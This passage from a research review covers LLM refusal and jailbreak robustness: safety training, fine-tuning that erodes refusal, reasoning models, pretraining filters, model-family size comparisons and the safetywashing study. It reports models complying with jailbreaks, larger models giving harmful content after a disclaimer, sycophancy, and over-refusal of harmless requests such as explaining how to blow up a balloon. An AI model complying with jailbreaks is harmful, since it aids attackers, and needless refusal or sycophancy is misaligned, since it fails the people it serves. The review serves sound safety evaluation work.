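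But safety training can also fail completely. Menezes and colleagues had tried DPO three times on this model and its predecessor. In one attempt, the training metrics were almost perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. Anyone who measures safety effort in examples or money would still count that attempt, even though it failed.

### What the training examples contain

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the amount of data fixed and changed the responses to harmful requests. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 examples of harmful requests. One set of models learned to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request." Another learned to give only a rationale explaining why the request is dangerous or illegal. A third learned to give both.

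The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models complied with after training. The last two columns cover harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so a high figure there is good.

| Model and training responses | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal and rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
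| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal and rationale | 1 | 0 | 49 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal only | 5 | 1 | 56 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B, rationale only | 4 | 6 | 75 | 77 |

Leaving out the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal. It also let through a few more harmful requests, mainly on MaliciousInstruct, but resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed. Kim and Kim think that stock refusals teach a model to react to surface features such as the words "blow up". One of their models, trained with both the rationale and the stock refusal, refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Rationales that named the specific request reduced over-refusal further, and the Llama model trained on them complied with 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

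The choice of harmless examples has a similar effect. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that 248 harmless examples built around phrases that trigger refusals caused much less over-refusal than about 22,000 general ones. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), adding harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording to refusal training reduced both over-refusal and unsafe answers in one set of experiments. Training Qwen3-8B on its own checked answers to harmless prompts, instead of another model's, reduced over-refusal but modestly increased unsafe answers.

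OpenAI also changed the goal of the training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. OpenAI trained one to refuse and the other to give answers that are safe in themselves. The two versions differed in broadly the same ways as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with the same two approaches, respectively. Without the matched pair, it would have been easy to attribute GPT-5 Thinking's behaviour to its greater capability.

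### How easily refusal is lost

Refusal can weaken without anyone intending it. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned 138 models on harmless data, each for only 200 training steps, and refusal weakened in 84 of them.

The effect on refusal depended heavily on the type of data. Fine-tuning the seven main models on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with a lightweight training method weakened refusal in all 21 runs, and harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points. Maths problems and medical questions mostly left refusal intact, although the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Chance also affected the results, since three runs with the same model and data could differ by as much as 26 points.

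Larger size may offer some protection. Under the lightweight method, the worst Qwen3 fine-tunes complied with 33.7% of harmful requests at 8 billion parameters, 35.8% at 14 billion and 21.9% at 32 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the same training recipe may simply change a larger model less.

Cao and colleagues' probes help to show what the fine-tuning had damaged. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the model and treats a high total as a sign of harm. They chose the weights using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests to the original chat model, then froze them. The frozen probes therefore test whether the original signal survives in the same form after fine-tuning. Training a new probe for each fine-tuned model would show only that information about harm was still present somewhere.

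At the end of the request, the frozen probe missed at most 3% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% in the models with weakened refusal. Across all 138 models, those with larger increases in harmful compliance tended to show a smaller gap between harmful and harmless requests at that later point (rank correlation −0.87).

Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave a model able to recognise harmful requests but less likely to refuse them. That would help explain why it takes little training to add or remove refusal.

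Extra safety training beforehand doesn't prevent the loss. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their DPO-trained models on 20,000 Alpaca examples, average attack success under the first jailbreak rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, slightly above its level before DPO. Models without DPO reached 73.5% after the same fine-tuning, so some of DPO's benefit remained. In a 14-billion-parameter model, using a probe to detect the surviving signal of harm and blocking the responses it flagged cut average attack success from 50.0% to 4.2%, with a small increase in over-refusal.

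Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tried to strengthen the step from recognising to declining. They identified one direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to harmfulness and another that corresponds to refusal. During training, a harmful request incurred a penalty unless it activated both:

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Each p measures how closely the activity lines up with one of the directions, and m is the level p should reach. The training penalized the model for activating either direction on harmless requests. Chua and colleagues applied the same rule to the beginning of the model's answer. Average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its original level in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and over-refusal also fell. The training also included ordinary refusals, which may account for part of the gain.

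Their measurements show that a model's recognition of harm does not always stay intact under a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks left the harmfulness signal in place and suppressed the refusal signal, much as harmless fine-tuning does. Others suppressed the harmfulness signal, which returned only once the model was already writing the harmful answer.

### Reducing the eagerness to please

Models might comply with harmful requests because they are sycophantic, meaning they flatter and agree too much. If so, developers could improve refusal by reducing sycophancy, without collecting more safety data. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

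Each model was trained on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, internal activity associated with sycophancy was also added during training and removed afterwards. Because the added activity already pushed the model towards sycophantic answers, the model itself had less to learn.

In the largest model, this method made sycophancy 62.0% less common than ordinary training on the same answers did, but refusal of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. Refusal fell in the smallest model, and adding activity in random directions sometimes improved refusal as much as the method did. Sycophancy and refusal evidently have to be trained and tested separately.

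The method did help when users pressed the model to comply. In the largest model, refusal under pressure rose by 41.1%, which recovered about 95% of the refusal lost to sycophantic training. But Wang, Zou and Wu selected the versions for this test, and they were reversing a loss that their own training had caused, so an ordinary chat model might gain much less.

### Reasoning before the answer

Developers can also use more computation for each answer. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes the hope that this lets them consider whether a request is safe. In one approach, deliberative alignment, developers train a model to reason about explicit safety principles before it answers.

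Without such training, reasoning can make a model less safe. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek's small reasoning models (7, 8 and 14 billion parameters) with the chain of thought on and off. The models were much safer with it off. Neither size nor safety training can explain the difference, because each model was the same in both cases.

Chen and colleagues then trained models to make the safety decision before they start to reason. They first trained a small classifier to predict which requests a safer model would refuse. They then trained the reasoning model to make the same predictions from its internal state before the chain of thought, and to refuse harmful requests immediately. The data consisted of about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of 313 harmful prompts that four of the models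 failed to refuse.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.0 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4 | 4.5 |

Doubling model size made failures to refuse somewhat less common in DeepSeek but not in Qwen3, while safety training brought them close to zero in all four models. The trained models reasoned about as well as before. However, any answer counted as a failure to refuse, even a useless one.

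Low failure rates like these can come with heavy over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after training on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples, which had produced large safety gains at every size. This training raised the model's over-refusal rate from 1.6% to 36.4%, while another method, SafePATH, raised it to 41.2%. With either method, the model handled every direct harmful request safely but did less well when it had to infer the harmful goal from information scattered through a long text.

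Developers can carry out deliberative alignment by training a smaller model on a stronger one's chains of thought, but this method also has limits. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that the smaller model could learn the reasoning patterns and still keep unsafe behaviour from its own base model.

### Changing the pretraining data

Safety work can begin before post-training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, then used it to filter 600 billion tokens of text. They also rewrote harmful web text in safer contexts, producing 100 billion tokens of synthetic data. They turned harmful prompts into refusals and educational material, and added tags that marked unsafe passages during pretraining. Together, these measures cut the attack success rate from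 38.8% to 8.4%. The result doesn't show how much each measure contributed.

Filtering training text works better for removing dangerous knowledge than for reducing a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text related to biological threats lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to tamper with. Removing toxic or generally harmful text was less successful. Two teams, one of them Maini and colleagues, found that safety-trained models were sometimes easier to attack if they were built on filtered text than on unfiltered text.

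One possible explanation is that a model needs to understand harmful behaviour to refuse it. Consistent with this, Meta's *Llama 2* reports that models pretrained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. Developers may therefore do best to remove specific technical knowledge but keep enough general material about harm for the model to recognise it. A model that lacks that technical knowledge can't give usable help even if fine-tuning removes its refusals.

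Some developers combine data filtering with safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus from which the developer removed explicit material and sensitive personal information. After pretraining, the developer separately trained one model for general ability and another for safety, then taught the final model to imitate both.

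## Released model families: larger against smaller versions

Few researchers can afford to train models with tens of billions of parameters, so most comparisons over a wide range of sizes use models that companies have released. Many companies release a model in several sizes, known as a model family. Comparing sizes within a family removes most of the differences between companies, though a company may have trained each size differently. In some families the larger models comply with fewer harmful requests, in others size makes no difference, and in at least one the larger models comply with more.

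### Falling, flat and rising

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, gave twelve models 400 harmful requests each, first in plain words and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The requests covered cybercrime, fraud, misinformation, harassment and topics close to weapons of mass destruction. An automated judge counted an attack as successful if the model complied with the request. Among replies to the jailbreak prompts, Pal separately counted those that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied.

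The table shows percentages for eight of the models. The last column subtracts the unclear replies from the successful jailbreaks. This is a harsh correction, because it assumes the judge wrongly counted every unclear reply as a success.

| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Unclear replies | Disguised minus unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 31.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 38.9 |
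| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 24.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 17.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 15.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8 | 25.4 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 6.0 | 41.0 | 5.8 | 35.2 |

Attack success fell steeply with size in both Qwen2.5 and Llama. But Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini resisted attacks far better than Llama-3.2-3B, which is nearly the same size, and better than Mixtral, which is twelve times larger. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only part of its network, about 13 billion parameters, for each token. Its result roughly fits the size trend if only those parameters are counted. But Mixtral is also the oldest model in the test, so weaker safety training would explain the result equally well.

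*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between size and robustness within model families. It tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families against four attack methods. Attack success was stable within each family but varied widely between families. One automated attack succeeded 31.8% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 30.2% of the time against the 13-billion version. The researchers had trained a 7-billion-parameter model from another family to resist this attack, which succeeded against it only 5.9% of the time.

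Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found in *SSP-Bench* that larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family gave harmful answers more often. They generated new harmful prompts, partly from reports of real incidents, because models may have seen the older public tests during training. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to these prompts and two other results from the study.

| Gemma 3 size | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Wrong answers to factual questions |
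|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.2 | 3.7 | 53.6 |
| 4B | 8.6 | 0.4 | 25.8 |
| 12B | 15.6 | 0.4 | 17.3 |
| 27B | 14.5 | 0.3 | 14.4 |

Deniz and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the largest model tended to open with an ethical disclaimer and then give the harmful content in full.

Other families behaved differently on the same prompts. In Qwen3.5, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 0.9% and 1.4% from 4 to 122 billion parameters. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, it fell from 2.9% at 20 billion to 0.6% at 120 billion. With the same test and the same judge, the trend was therefore rising, flat or falling depending on the family, which suggests that differences in method don't fully explain why studies disagree.

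The Gemma 3 figures need some caution, however. The paper elsewhere reports a safe rate of 13.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model under the same judge, compared with 85.5% here, and doesn't explain the difference. The percentages also imply that the Gemma 3 models were tested on a different number of prompts from the other families. Comparisons within Gemma 3 are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 or gpt-oss.

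### Percentage points and odds

Pal's results could mean that larger models are better at resisting jailbreaks in particular, or only that they fail less often to begin with. Disguising the requests raised attack success by 59.0 percentage points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 10.8 points in the largest. This more than fivefold gap may reflect the models' very different starting rates rather than a difference in sensitivity to jailbreaks, because a given weakening of refusal produces a smaller rise in points when the starting rate is close to zero.

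Odds allow for this, as they did for the STAR-1 results. If p is the attack success rate, the odds of success are p / (1 − p). For the two models:

- Qwen2.5-0.5B: the odds rose from 0.118 / 0.882 = 0.134 to 0.708 / 0.292 = 2.42, a factor of 18.1.
- Qwen2.5-72B: the odds rose from 0.018 / 0.982 = 0.0183 to 0.126 / 0.874 = 0.144, a factor of 7.9.

The log-odds shifts, which are the natural logarithms of these factors, are 2.90 and 2.06, much closer together than the rises of 59.0 and 10.8 percentage points. If the disguise had also multiplied the large model's odds by 18.1, its attack success would have risen from 1.8% to about 25%, an increase of only 23 points. Much of the gap in points would therefore have appeared even if the disguise had multiplied both models' odds by the same factor.

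The increase in percentage points measures how many more harmful answers an attacker gets per hundred requests, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to release a model. By that measure, the small model is much worse. The log-odds shift measures how strongly the disguise affected a model, given its starting level. It was between 1.7 and 2.9 for all twelve models, so most of the larger models' advantage was already present with plain requests.

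There may still be a real difference between 2.90 and 2.06, but the standard errors are 0.19 and 0.41, so the difference is just under two standard errors and can't be established from these data. The 2.06 is less certain because only about seven of the 400 plain requests succeeded against the large model. If the judge mislabelled even 1% of harmless replies as harmful, about four of those seven successes would be mistakes. Assuming that error rate, and that the judge catches 90% of real successes, Pal recalculated the shifts as 3.27 and 2.80. With a false-positive rate above about 1.8%, the large model's successes on plain requests could all be errors, and there would be no meaningful shift to calculate.

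### When a model is too weak to be harmful

A strict definition of jailbreak success can make a small model appear safe when it is merely unable to do what an attacker wants. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven jailbreak methods on twelve models from the Llama and GPT series, counting an attack as successful only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones. The researchers' explanation, which they did not test separately, is that smaller models were worse at following long jailbreaks with several steps and gave answers that were incoherent or missed the point.

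Mazeika and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by counting attempts. For a request to write a program that secretly records keystrokes, the attack counted as successful if the model clearly tried to write one, even if the code contained errors. They made an exception for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the output had to contain the text itself. On those requests, attack success was higher for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the text.

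The most direct measurement comes from Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models harmful requests with a link to a web page containing relevant material, and studied the answers of models that read the page. An automated audit then sorted the answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful. The table shows what percentage of these were real refusals and what percentage were failures, such as misunderstanding the request.

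| Models | Refusals, English | Failures, English | Refusals, Igbo | Failures, Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–14B parameters | 70.1 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 71.1 |
| 27–31B parameters | 72.9 | 11.8 | 55.2 | 39.0 |
| Closed commercial models | 90.9 | 5.5 | 65.6 | 27.8 |

For the smallest models, almost a quarter of the apparently safe answers in English were failures rather than refusals, compared with nearly three quarters in Igbo, a language with little text on the web. Across four such languages, these models' harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% because failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0% of all answers. The models refused about a quarter of the time in either case, so the fall in harmful answers does not show an improvement in safety.

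Nawal and colleagues did not have people check the audit's labels. Their groups also differ in training and in the filters that companies add, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from size.

A small model can have a low harm score even if it is capable of giving harmful instructions. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test built around US crimes, reports that Gemma-2B refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of harmful requests, depending on the attack. But when a jailbreak succeeded, the model could give instructions about as specific as those from larger models. The refusal figures count any response given an automated grader's lowest score as a refusal.

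Both explanations probably apply to Gemma 3. The 1-billion-parameter model answered more than half of the factual questions wrong, so it must often lack the knowledge to help with harmful requests. In one example in *SSP-Bench*, a user asked how to word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators wouldn't remove them. The smallest model gave general advice on phrasing but no way to get past moderators, and the judge labelled the answer safe. The largest model described several ways to get past them. In another example, the smallest model flatly refused to help manipulate a colleague, and the largest complied. The published rates don't separate refusals from harmless answers, so the rise from 6.2% to 14.5% can't be attributed entirely to weaker refusal.

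Inability can't explain Pal's results in the same way, because there the small models had the highest attack success rates. Those rates may be too high, however, because the judge could have counted confused replies as successes if they contained harmful fragments. It must have done so at least occasionally for Qwen2.5-0.5B, because successful attacks and unclear replies add up to 101.9%. Subtracting all the unclear replies almost eliminates the difference between the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters (39.7% against 38.9%), but the 72-billion version remains far lower at 11.2%. The improvement from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters may therefore consist mostly of clearer answers, while the improvement from 7 to 72 billion needs another explanation.

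### Different attacks

Some of the conflict may come from differences in the attacks. In Pal's study, the models ranked almost identically on plain and disguised requests (rank correlation 0.96), but the jailbreak prompts were fixed in advance. Many of the attacks in *HarmBench* adapt to the model, which could cancel an advantage that larger models have against familiar prompts. Pal suggests this as one reason for the disagreement and cites a study of DeepSeek's small reasoning models. In that study, an adaptive attack succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion.

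But adaptive attacks don't always remove the benefit of size. In the refusal task described earlier, Howe and colleagues used automated attacks on Qwen2.5 models, and the attacks succeeded less often with each increase in model size.

Pal also points out that the smallest models in the new study are much smaller than most in *HarmBench*. That may explain some of the difference, but the largest fall in Qwen2.5 came between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range that *HarmBench* covered.

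### Different set-ups and different training

Pal also ran the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models differently. Pal ran models below 8 billion parameters on a free Google processor, with their weights compressed to four bits each, and used online services for the larger ones. Earlier research suggests that this much compression usually affects refusal only mildly, so it is unlikely to explain a 39-point fall by itself. But the online services may also have added their own safety filters.

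The models also used different settings for choosing tokens. The small Qwen2.5 and Llama models chose partly at random, Phi-3.5-mini always chose the most likely token, and the online models used their providers' settings. This could have contributed to Phi's good result. Running one model both ways would show how much the settings matter, but Pal acknowledges not having done this.

Errors by the judge add uncertainty, particularly for the weakest models. One person rechecked about 80 replies from each model. Agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B. Across the twelve models, agreement fell almost linearly as attack success rose (r = −0.96). Kappa doesn't show whether the judge's errors made the small models look better or worse. The gap between most small models and the large ones remains after unclear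 replies are subtracted, but Phi-3.5-mini's position is less certain. It is about 8 points worse than Llama-3.1-70B on the original figures and nearly level with it after the subtraction.

A more serious problem, as with Howe and colleagues' refusal task, is that outsiders don't know whether each size received the same safety training. Pal's small Llama models come from release 3.2 and the large one from 3.1. Small models may also differ from their larger relatives in more than size, because developers often compress small models or train them to imitate larger ones, as *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* explains (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025).

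Their study tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, all with the same settings for choosing words, and found that vulnerability was related to training details more than to size. Models trained only on written examples were usually 10–40% more robust than counterparts also trained with direct preference optimisation. If a company used this extra stage for only some sizes, the resulting difference could therefore look like an effect of size.

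But the study covers a narrow range of sizes, and its models come from 15 families, so differences between developers could hide a size trend. Pal notes that in one family, a 1.6-billion-parameter model was about four times easier to attack with plain requests than the 12-billion-parameter version.

### What a family comparison can show

Released families are good evidence that size alone does not ensure refusal. Phi-3.5-mini outperformed a much larger model from another company, and larger Gemma 3 models gave more unsafe answers than smaller ones. These results have weaknesses, but Mazeika and colleagues also found flat trends across model sizes in six families, using a method that gave small models no credit for being too incompetent to carry out a harmful request.

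Families are much less useful for measuring how much size contributes. If a developer put the same safety effort (e) into every model in a family, the slope of harmful compliance against size in the earlier equation, H = a − b·s − c·e − d·(s × e), would be −(b + d·e). This combines the benefit of size alone (b) with the benefit of size making safety training more effective (d), and testing more sizes from the same family would not separate them. If effort varied with size, the slope would also include the effect of that variation. The steep fall in Qwen2.5 is therefore compatible with any of the three answers, including that size contributes nothing and Alibaba gave its larger models better safety training.

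## The safetywashing study: which safety scores follow capability

Comparisons within a model family usually use one kind of test on a few models. In a study led by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Ren and colleagues ran a large set of safety benchmarks (standard tests with fixed questions and scoring) on 26 chat models from eight developers and checked which scores rose with the models' general ability. About half did, but the scores for resistance to jailbreaks, which matter most for refusal, did not.

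### What safetywashing means

Safety and general ability are hard to separate in a language model. A more capable model makes fewer careless mistakes, so it should cause fewer accidents, but it can also do more damage when someone misuses it. The difference is clearer in ordinary computing, where a faster computer isn't more secure and nobody would present a speed increase as security research. A language model developer can safetywash simply by training a larger model and announcing its higher score on a test labelled "safety". Ren and colleagues want developers to show differential progress instead, meaning an improvement in safety beyond what greater capability alone would bring.

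Before the study, Adam Scholl (2022) used "safetywashing" as the title of a LessWrong post, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look less harmful to the environment than they are.

Ren and colleagues describe three causes of safetywashing. Companies want to look responsible, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. Researchers want grants, so they describe work on capabilities in terms of safety. And people tend to accept work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research, whatever it contains. Only some of this involves an intention to mislead. *beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a commercial motive. Making AI safe is difficult and can be expensive, so a company may prefer to overstate its efforts, for instance by publicising a safety team that has little power. If that works, the company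 has less reason to make its AI safe.

### Turning many test scores into one

To find out which safety scores simply follow capability, Ren and colleagues first needed a measure of capability. They built it from twelve ordinary benchmarks, which included maths problems, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning, in four steps:

1. Put the results in a table, B, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.
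2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every benchmark then has an average of 0 and the same spread, so one with widely varying scores can't dominate.
3. Find the set of weights that makes the weighted sum of a model's results vary as much as possible from model to model. These weights are the first principal component, PC₁.
4. Multiply each model's standardised results by the weights and add them up: capabilities score = B · PC₁.

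The method works well only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the others, and these models did. The single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. They compared each safety ranking with the capabilities ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared the safety rankings with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate.

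### A worked example with invented models

The five models in this table and their results are invented. The table covers two capability tests and two safety tests, all scored in per cent.

| Invented model | Capability test 1 | Capability test 2 | Capabilities score | Ethics quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | −1.5 | 45 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 20 | −1.0 | 40 | 60 |
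| D | 60 | 50 | 1.0 | 70 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 2.0 | 80 | 80 |

Test 1 has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model E's result of 70 becomes (70 − 50) / 14.1 = 1.41. Its result on test 2 also becomes 1.41. Because there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, the first principal component gives each a weight of 0.71. Model E's capabilities score is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 2.0. Across the five models, this score captures 85% of the variation in the two tests.

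From least to most capable, the models run A, C, B, D, E. When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. On the ethics quiz, only A and C swap places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On jailbreaks, the least capable model comes first and the second most capable comes last, and the differences are 4, 0, 0, 3 and 1, so Σd² = 26 and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

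Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so these would be 90% and −30%. A developer could raise its score on the invented quiz just by building a more capable model, but that probably wouldn't raise its score on jailbreaks.

### Which scores followed capability

It is a matter of judgement how high a correlation must be before a safety test is really a capability test. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5% correlation between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure much the same thing. They also report that the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treat anything below 40% as low.

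The table shows part of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | answers language questions designed to fool older models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
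| MT-Bench | gives conversational answers that a judge model prefers | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| CrowS-Pairs | does not favour stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Automated jailbreaks (GCG) | resists the attack | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists the attack | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Automated jailbreaks (TAP) | resists the attack | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
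| WMDP, biology | gets questions on dangerous biology wrong | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The first four tests have little in common except that a knowledgeable, attentive model does well on them. ETHICS tests whether a model understands what is morally relevant in a situation. Sycophancy tests measure behaviour, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to follow capability and that scores on tests of behaviour may not, although they advise measuring each benchmark instead of relying on this distinction. Their results fit the difference between recognising harm and declining to help. Scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, also followed capability closely (71.7%), so a high score is poor evidence that a model will refuse harmful requests.

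Even two halves of the same benchmark can measure different things. In one half of BBQ, a test of social bias, the text doesn't say which of two people did something, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information. In the other half, a careful reader can find the answer in the text. Results on the first half had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, compared with 76.8% for the second. BBQ's creators included the second half for comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result. The practice seems to have continued, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

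### Why the weapons test comes out so negative

The strongest negative correlations with capability were on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity.

These figures are less alarming than they look, because their negative sign comes from the scoring. WMDP is meant to check whether a developer has suppressed dangerous knowledge, so Ren and colleagues count a wrong answer as the safe one. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly gets a safety score of 40%. More capable models know more biology, including dangerous biology, so they score lower. Without the inversion, the same answers would give a correlation of +87.5%, and WMDP would look like any other knowledge test. Ren and colleagues say the negative correlation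 is obvious for a test of this kind.

WMDP therefore isn't evidence that larger models are less willing to refuse. It does show why a more capable model can be less safe at the same refusal rate, since it has more dangerous knowledge to reveal. Because the scoring is inverted, developers can't improve a model's WMDP score by scaling it up, which makes the test hard to use for safetywashing.

### Jailbreaks and plain requests

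For jailbreaks, Ren and colleagues used the 410 harmful requests in *HarmBench*. They tested the requests in plain form, inside 1,405 human-written templates meant to get around safety training, and with two kinds of automated attack. The safety score was the share of attempts that failed. The table gives this score's correlation with capability for base models and for chat models.

| Requests | Base models | Chat models |
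|---|---|---|
| Plain | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| Automated jailbreaks (TAP) | −78.7% | −42.8% |
| Automated jailbreaks (GCG) | −61.5% | −28.4% |

The more capable base models gave harmful answers more often. If scale alone produced refusal, these correlations should be positive, and those for base models should be the best evidence of it. The most likely reason for the base models' result is again that weak models often fail to give usable help, so a lower safety score may reflect greater ability, with no change in willingness.

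In chat models the correlations are much closer to zero. The base and chat models come from the same families, so post-training must have weakened the link between capability and harmful answers. It probably did this both by teaching weaker models to follow requests, which would remove some of their accidental safety, and by teaching stronger ones to refuse. But it did not reverse the relationship, as it would have if the more capable models had gained much more from safety training than the weaker ones.

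The correlations also varied with the kind of harm. For plain requests to chat models, they ranged from −38.7% for misinformation to +7.3% for a category labelled "harmful". CybersecEval2, a related set of cybersecurity tests, includes requests for help with cyberattacks. More capable chat models responded safely to these requests more often (40.4%), but more capable base models did not (−19.6%). We would expect this pattern if scale made safety training more effective, but it is a single result, and the 40.4% is right at the edge of what the study calls low.

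None of the jailbreak scores accounts for over-refusal. CybersecEval2 includes a test of false refusals, whose scores had a correlation of −24.9% with capability in chat models, but Ren and colleagues analysed each test separately. The study therefore can't show whether more capable models were better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, the kind of improvement scale seems most likely to bring.

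### Working on what scale will not fix

Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse as models become more capable. They draw on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that AI methods that make use of more computation keep outperforming those designed around a fixed amount. If a safety benchmark measures something worthwhile but follows capability closely, the next generation of models will probably do better on it without help from safety researchers. By this reasoning, jailbreaks deserve more attention than misconceptions.

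*Safetywashing* also argues that the best possible safety technique would tie a safety property to capability, so that every later improvement in models made them safer too. In the equation used earlier, this technique would be a kind of effort with a large d, the term for scale and effort together. If a widely used technique made resistance to jailbreaks rise with capability, researchers could move on to other problems. Developers would still have to spend effort on the technique, but each larger model would benefit more from it.

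The study ends with three recommendations:

1. Anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report how closely it follows capability.
2. Benchmark designers should look for safety properties that do not follow capability, so that developers have to make differential progress to improve their scores.
3. Developers should not claim that a model is safer unless they have made such progress, and should not use benchmarks that closely follow capability to support the claim.

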